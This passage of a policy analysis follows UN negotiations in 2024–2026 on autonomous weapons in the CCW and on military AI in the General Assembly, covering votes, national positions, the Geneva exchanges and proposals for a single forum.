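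Russia has explained itself less fully. Its mission in Geneva did not respond when Løvold asked about Schialer's proposal. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as saying that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they met informally all week and could not carry out their formal review of the treaty.

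Russia opposed the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, saying it wanted to protect the CCW, and then kept the CCW's main conference from opening properly. Both actions make sense if Russia mainly wants to keep discussion of autonomous weapons in a forum where it has a veto, though that is an inference from its conduct.

The states seeking a treaty think general principles are too vague for machines that choose their own targets. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists further concerns, including an arms race, the spread of the weapons and a lower threshold for going to war. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for bans on weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Guterres, speaking by video, urged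 delegates to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

By the middle of the week, 98 states had backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

### The last night

The most detailed account of how the text changed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and much of what he describes happened in private.

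By Thursday evening, on his account, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark words not yet agreed. On Friday a compromise appeared for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The treaty's supporters then conceded the wording in steps, first to a plain protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

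At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions that Guterres had asked for were gone.

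Other reports broadly support Løvold's account. Rauf also says the prohibitions were dropped at Russia's insistence, and Politico reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations all week. But Russia and the United States were less isolated than Løvold's headline suggests. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a mixture of binding and voluntary provisions. A Brazilian diplomat said the treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

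The decision gives the GGE ten days of meetings a year, beginning on 1 March 2027. The group must produce a document specifying how the law of armed conflict applies to LAWS and how to put that law into practice, and must consider whether the law needs further development. Its 2028 report will recommend, again by consensus, what legal form the document should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

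Nakamitsu, UNODA's head, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, given Guterres's hopes for a binding deal in 2026. She has a point, since the new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the previous one covered only its elements. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Both judgments are fair, but the achievement is small for three years' work because the parties have again postponed the question that divides them most.

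### Did the Pact make a difference?

On lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the Pact mostly restated an existing compromise. Its key phrase came from the 2023 mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and the Pact gave the group no new deadline or powers. The General Assembly had begun passing resolutions on LAWS before the Pact and would probably have continued without it.

The Pact widened the agreement by committing the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW to the same formula. It also made "an instrument" the aim, whereas the 2023 mandate had called only for "elements". The CCW's parties adopted the same aim in November 2026, but there is little reason to credit the Pact for that. The GGE had by then finished the elements, so drafting the instrument was the obvious next job, and Løvold's account of the final negotiations does not mention the Pact.

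The Pact referred to the GGE, which meets in Geneva, but less than three months later 166 states voted for consultations in New York on autonomous weapons.

### Should supporters of a treaty leave the CCW?

The CCW's parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003. Supporters of a treaty could instead ask the Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Neither Russia nor the United States could then remove a prohibition on its own. Stop Killer Robots has argued since 2024 for a forum open to all states "where progress cannot be blocked".

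The usual objection to a treaty is that the major military powers would not join. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of states with advanced technology, and 日本時事新聞 makes the same argument about Japan's own position. A treaty without Japan's neighbours China, North Korea and Russia would bind Japan but leave their weapons unregulated.

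This objection is serious, but it also applies to the CCW, since Russia could allow a protocol to be adopted and never join it. The CCW offers a chance to involve the major powers in the drafting, and the September text shows the drawback of doing so. Still, a voluntary document that the United States and Russia followed could protect more civilians than a strict treaty that neither had signed. It is uncertain whether they would follow it, and the November decision does not provide for anyone to check.

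Supporters of leaving should also be careful with the figure of 163 votes. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, a smaller but still large majority. Britain, Japan and South Korea did not oppose or abstain on the 2025 resolution, yet a year later the EU diplomats listed all three among those resisting binding rules. States near Russia have had doubts too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*, but only Poland did so in 2025. A treaty without Britain, Japan or South Korea would have much less influence on how armies design their weapons.

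An outside process therefore looks feasible, but less attractive than the Assembly's votes suggest. The November compromise also makes it harder to start one soon, because hesitant governments can now say that the GGE is drafting an instrument and should have time to finish. Rauf expects the choice to depend on what the group produces in 2027 and 2028. The states that want a treaty could use those two years to find out privately who would join them in negotiating outside the CCW if the GGE cannot agree to recommend a binding protocol.

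## The separate UN talks on AI in the military domain

The General Assembly took up military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons in December 2024, when it asked governments for their views. It held a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. In October its First Committee approved a "structured dialogue", but the Assembly has not begun to negotiate rules.

### The first resolution and the report

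The Netherlands and South Korea led the first resolution, 79/239 (*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024), which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. In it, governments affirmed that international law applies throughout the "life cycle" of military AI, from early design until an army takes a system out of service. They specifically included human rights law, which caused trouble a year later.

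Governments also listed risks, including an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the technology to armed groups. According to UN Press, 165 states voted for the draft in the First Committee and only North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States voted in favour, while Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained.

Guterres's June 2025 report on the submissions, A/80/78, covered opportunities and risks, proposals for norms and possible next steps. It also covered the combination of AI with cyber tools, biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons, a much wider subject than targeting. Russia had voted against the resolution but still sent a detailed submission.

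Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI, and the Dutch and South Koreans responded with something smaller.

### The second resolution

The main addition in their 2025 draft was three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee on 6 November that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies. The sponsors therefore wanted to proceed step by step, with no fixed endpoint, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

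The Secretariat put the cost at $77,600. Most of that was for interpretation and documents, with $9,500 for two UNODA officials to travel to Geneva and $2,400 for a sound technician and a recording operator. The Secretariat said it would try to cover this from its existing budget, and warned that it could do the work only if it had enough cash.

The committee voted separately on 14 paragraphs and kept them all, with no more than four votes against any of them. The two paragraphs on international law, including human rights law, drew the most abstentions, 11 and 12. India supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on both because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and does not accept that human rights obligations apply there.

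The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. UNODA's (2026) notice to governments gave the adoption date as 5 December, which is the date on the document. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained (UN Press, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, which abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution the same day, was in neither group.

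### Why the United States changed its vote

The American delegate said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". She argued that the resolution could be the first step towards a global regime with central control over the technology and over American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. She also rejected any role for human rights law in military AI. She said the United States would discuss military AI with other countries, but outside the UN.

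The United States' new opposition to UN resolutions on military AI is explained more by its change of government than by changes to the text. The 2024 resolution had already applied human rights law to military AI, and the United States voted for it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the new position to President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI and to technology companies' claims that even mild international controls would hold them back.

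The United States objected partly to where the process might lead, and the Assembly has added a step each year. But the resolution the United States opposed provided for a meeting and a factual summary, neither of which gives the UN control over any army. Even if the process led to a treaty, the United States could decline to join.

### What Russia and others object to

Russia objects mainly to the phrase "responsible use". Its delegate called this an exclusively Western approach and said that criteria such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" do not exist in humanitarian law. He also said the sponsors exaggerated the risks, since AI in weapons can reduce errors, and he objected to including companies and campaigners in the talks.

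Russia saw little value in the Geneva meeting and expected delegations to repeat familiar positions, as it said they had at the consultations on autonomous weapons in New York that May. It complained that nobody had settled the status of the final summary or how states would approve it. It suggested holding the talks at no extra cost in the UN Disarmament Commission instead, where all UN members discuss disarmament and new technologies were already on the agenda.

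The point about cost is fair but minor, because the sums are small. The Commission also works by consensus, so Russia could block any conclusion there, as it can in the CCW.

Other governments had doubts about the word "responsible" for different reasons. Iran, which abstained on the resolution, called it ambiguous and feared that a few countries would use it to restrict everyone else's access to technology. Mexico voted in favour but said that states had never agreed on what responsible use means and that the sponsors should not decide it for them. It also complained of resistance to clear language on human control.

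Egypt, another supporter, also wanted stronger wording on human control and said the text should not treat the opportunities of military AI as equal to its dangers. The 167 supporters therefore included governments that were content with a cautious text and others that wanted a much tougher one, and a vote on actual rules would probably divide them.

### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA wrote and published the programme, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which set out 13 sessions and listed questions for most of them. One of the first questions was "What is the 'military domain'?" The phrase was in the title of a resolution that the Assembly had adopted eighteen months earlier. Belarus had abstained on that resolution, giving the lack of clear definitions as one of its reasons.

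Three sessions covered the life cycle of military AI systems. The first was on design and testing, including how the choice of data affects a system's later behaviour. Another was on deployment and use, and the third was on sale, purchase and retirement.

This division is useful because some failures begin long before an attack. For example, a company might train a targeting aid mostly on images of deserts, and an army might then use it in a city. An officer with a minute to approve its suggestion would have little chance of noticing the problem, but the people who tested or bought the system could have caught it. UNODA asked delegates about the limits of current testing and what a government needs to know to buy such systems sensibly.

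The programme listed speakers from outside the usual diplomatic circle, including a Microsoft director, an engineer from the Indian drone maker ideaForge, a legal adviser from the ICRC and an official from Kenya's defence ministry. A researcher from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy was due to speak on current trends, although Russia had voted against the meeting.

The United States did not attend, according to Klare. He reports that American forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets during the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026. The American absence was a loss because no official was there to explain how officers checked Maven's suggestions.

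Many participants warned that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for human judgment. They feared that this, together with technical errors, would kill civilians and escalate conflicts by accident. Many speakers insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Participants did not agree on what to do about these dangers. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, asked states to consider follow-up steps in time for the Assembly's autumn session.

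UNODA's remaining task was to write the factual summary for the First Committee. The relevant paragraphs of the resolution, quoted on UNODA's page on the meeting, contain no procedure for approving the summary. This spared the office a dispute over wording, but it also means no government has to endorse it.

### The structured dialogue

The First Committee approved the third Dutch and South Korean resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour. The text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website.

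The 171 votes are five more than Klare reports for the committee vote a year earlier. Better attendance could account for the whole increase, since 17 of the UN's 193 members took no part in the 2025 committee vote, so the increase does not show that any opponent has changed its mind. The total alone also does not show how the United States or Russia voted.

The full Assembly had begun voting on the committee's resolutions by 4 December. That day, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN reported that the Assembly had passed a Chinese text on the peaceful uses of technology. The military AI resolution is very unlikely to fail, since 171 states supported it in committee.

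The word "structured" suggests something more regular than the June exchanges. The dialogue will be progress if its sessions build on one another and states write some conclusions of their own. Otherwise, it may become the annual repetition of positions that Russia predicted. The sponsors have kept the word "responsible", so states will probably argue over its meaning again early in the dialogue.

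### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2025 the Assembly also adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. These are the sensors, computers and communications that leaders use to learn of an attack and give orders. Mexico and other states proposed the resolution, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The resolution's first paragraph, reproduced in NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

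The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against it. China did not vote against it. The Assembly cannot enforce its demand, and most of the governments that have such systems rejected it.

Even if states obeyed the resolution, its wording would not necessarily keep AI out of nuclear command systems. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will, which supported the resolution, pointed this out in its *First Committee Monitor*. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still act on a false warning from an AI system. Klare warns that someone could also corrupt the data such a system relies on and so prompt a hasty launch.

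### Summits and a research centre

The Netherlands and South Korea also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which take place outside the UN. The first was in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in September 2024. Only 35 states backed the text of the 2026 summit.

Far fewer states endorsed the summit text than the 171 that voted in favour at the UN. A state that votes for a UN dialogue agrees to keep talking, while one that endorses a summit text puts its name to statements about how armed forces should behave. The lower figure may be the better guide to how many governments would now accept even voluntary principles. Russia has criticised the UN resolutions for promoting the summits, which it calls non-inclusive, and Mexico has similar worries about small groups of like-minded countries setting standards for the rest.

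UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States had all helped fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October the centre was due to open a forum for governments, companies and researchers working on military AI, though Geiss was vague about what it would do. The centre also planned work on armed groups, which he said already use AI for planning and logistics.

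Its most concrete project is a set of voluntary guidelines for companies. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, published on UNIDIR's website, Khotcholava (2026) argues for them on the grounds that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before any army deploys it. The Assembly's resolutions are addressed to states, so the guidelines could reach people the diplomatic talks mostly miss. But companies could ignore them without penalty.

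The United States and Russia voted against a three-day meeting but paid for this centre, most likely because research does not commit them to anything. A UNIDIR study cannot become an Assembly resolution unless governments propose and adopt one, and a government that pays for the centre may gain some say in what the centre studies. Still, the centre has the support of all five powers, which neither set of UN talks on military AI has.

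### One forum for all military AI?

Guterres's dedicated process could eventually become a single UN forum for every military use of AI, including autonomous weapons. Diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons and targeting aids in separate meetings, and small delegations may struggle to follow both. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the recent UN discussions as yet another forum on the subject. In June, UNODA asked delegates how they could avoid fragmentation and duplicated effort.

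The main argument against a merger is that it would damage the talks on autonomous weapons, which are years ahead of the wider talks on military AI. In a new forum, governments that don't want a treaty could reopen the GGE's agreed description of these weapons and ask everyone to wait for a broader agreement. Supporters of a treaty would have to win the same arguments again while negotiating on more subjects.

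A separate forum for the other uses of AI would pose less of a threat, though some of the same diplomats and UNODA staff would have to serve both it and the GGE. The GGE has few meeting days, so there is room in the calendar for both. A shortage of staff and money seems more likely to be a problem than scheduling, because the Secretariat was unsure it could find the cash for three days of talks.

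The concern about duplication is weaker. Belarus said states should discuss military AI in the GGE and the Disarmament Commission, but most targeting aids fall outside the GGE's mandate. The Commission could discuss them, but Russia or any other member could block this.

A single forum would also have to choose between consensus and majority voting. One government could hold up work on every military use of AI under consensus, but some of the leading military powers might not attend a forum that used majority voting, as the United States' absence in June suggests.

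For now, leaving autonomous weapons to the GGE and other military uses of AI to the structured dialogue makes more sense than combining the two processes. The dialogue should start with matters the GGE does not cover, such as the testing and purchase of targeting aids. It could also adopt the GGE's safeguards against biased data and operators who trust the system too much, since both problems arise just as easily when an officer makes the final decision. If the GGE cannot agree on a legal form for its instrument in 2028, combining the two would risk much less.
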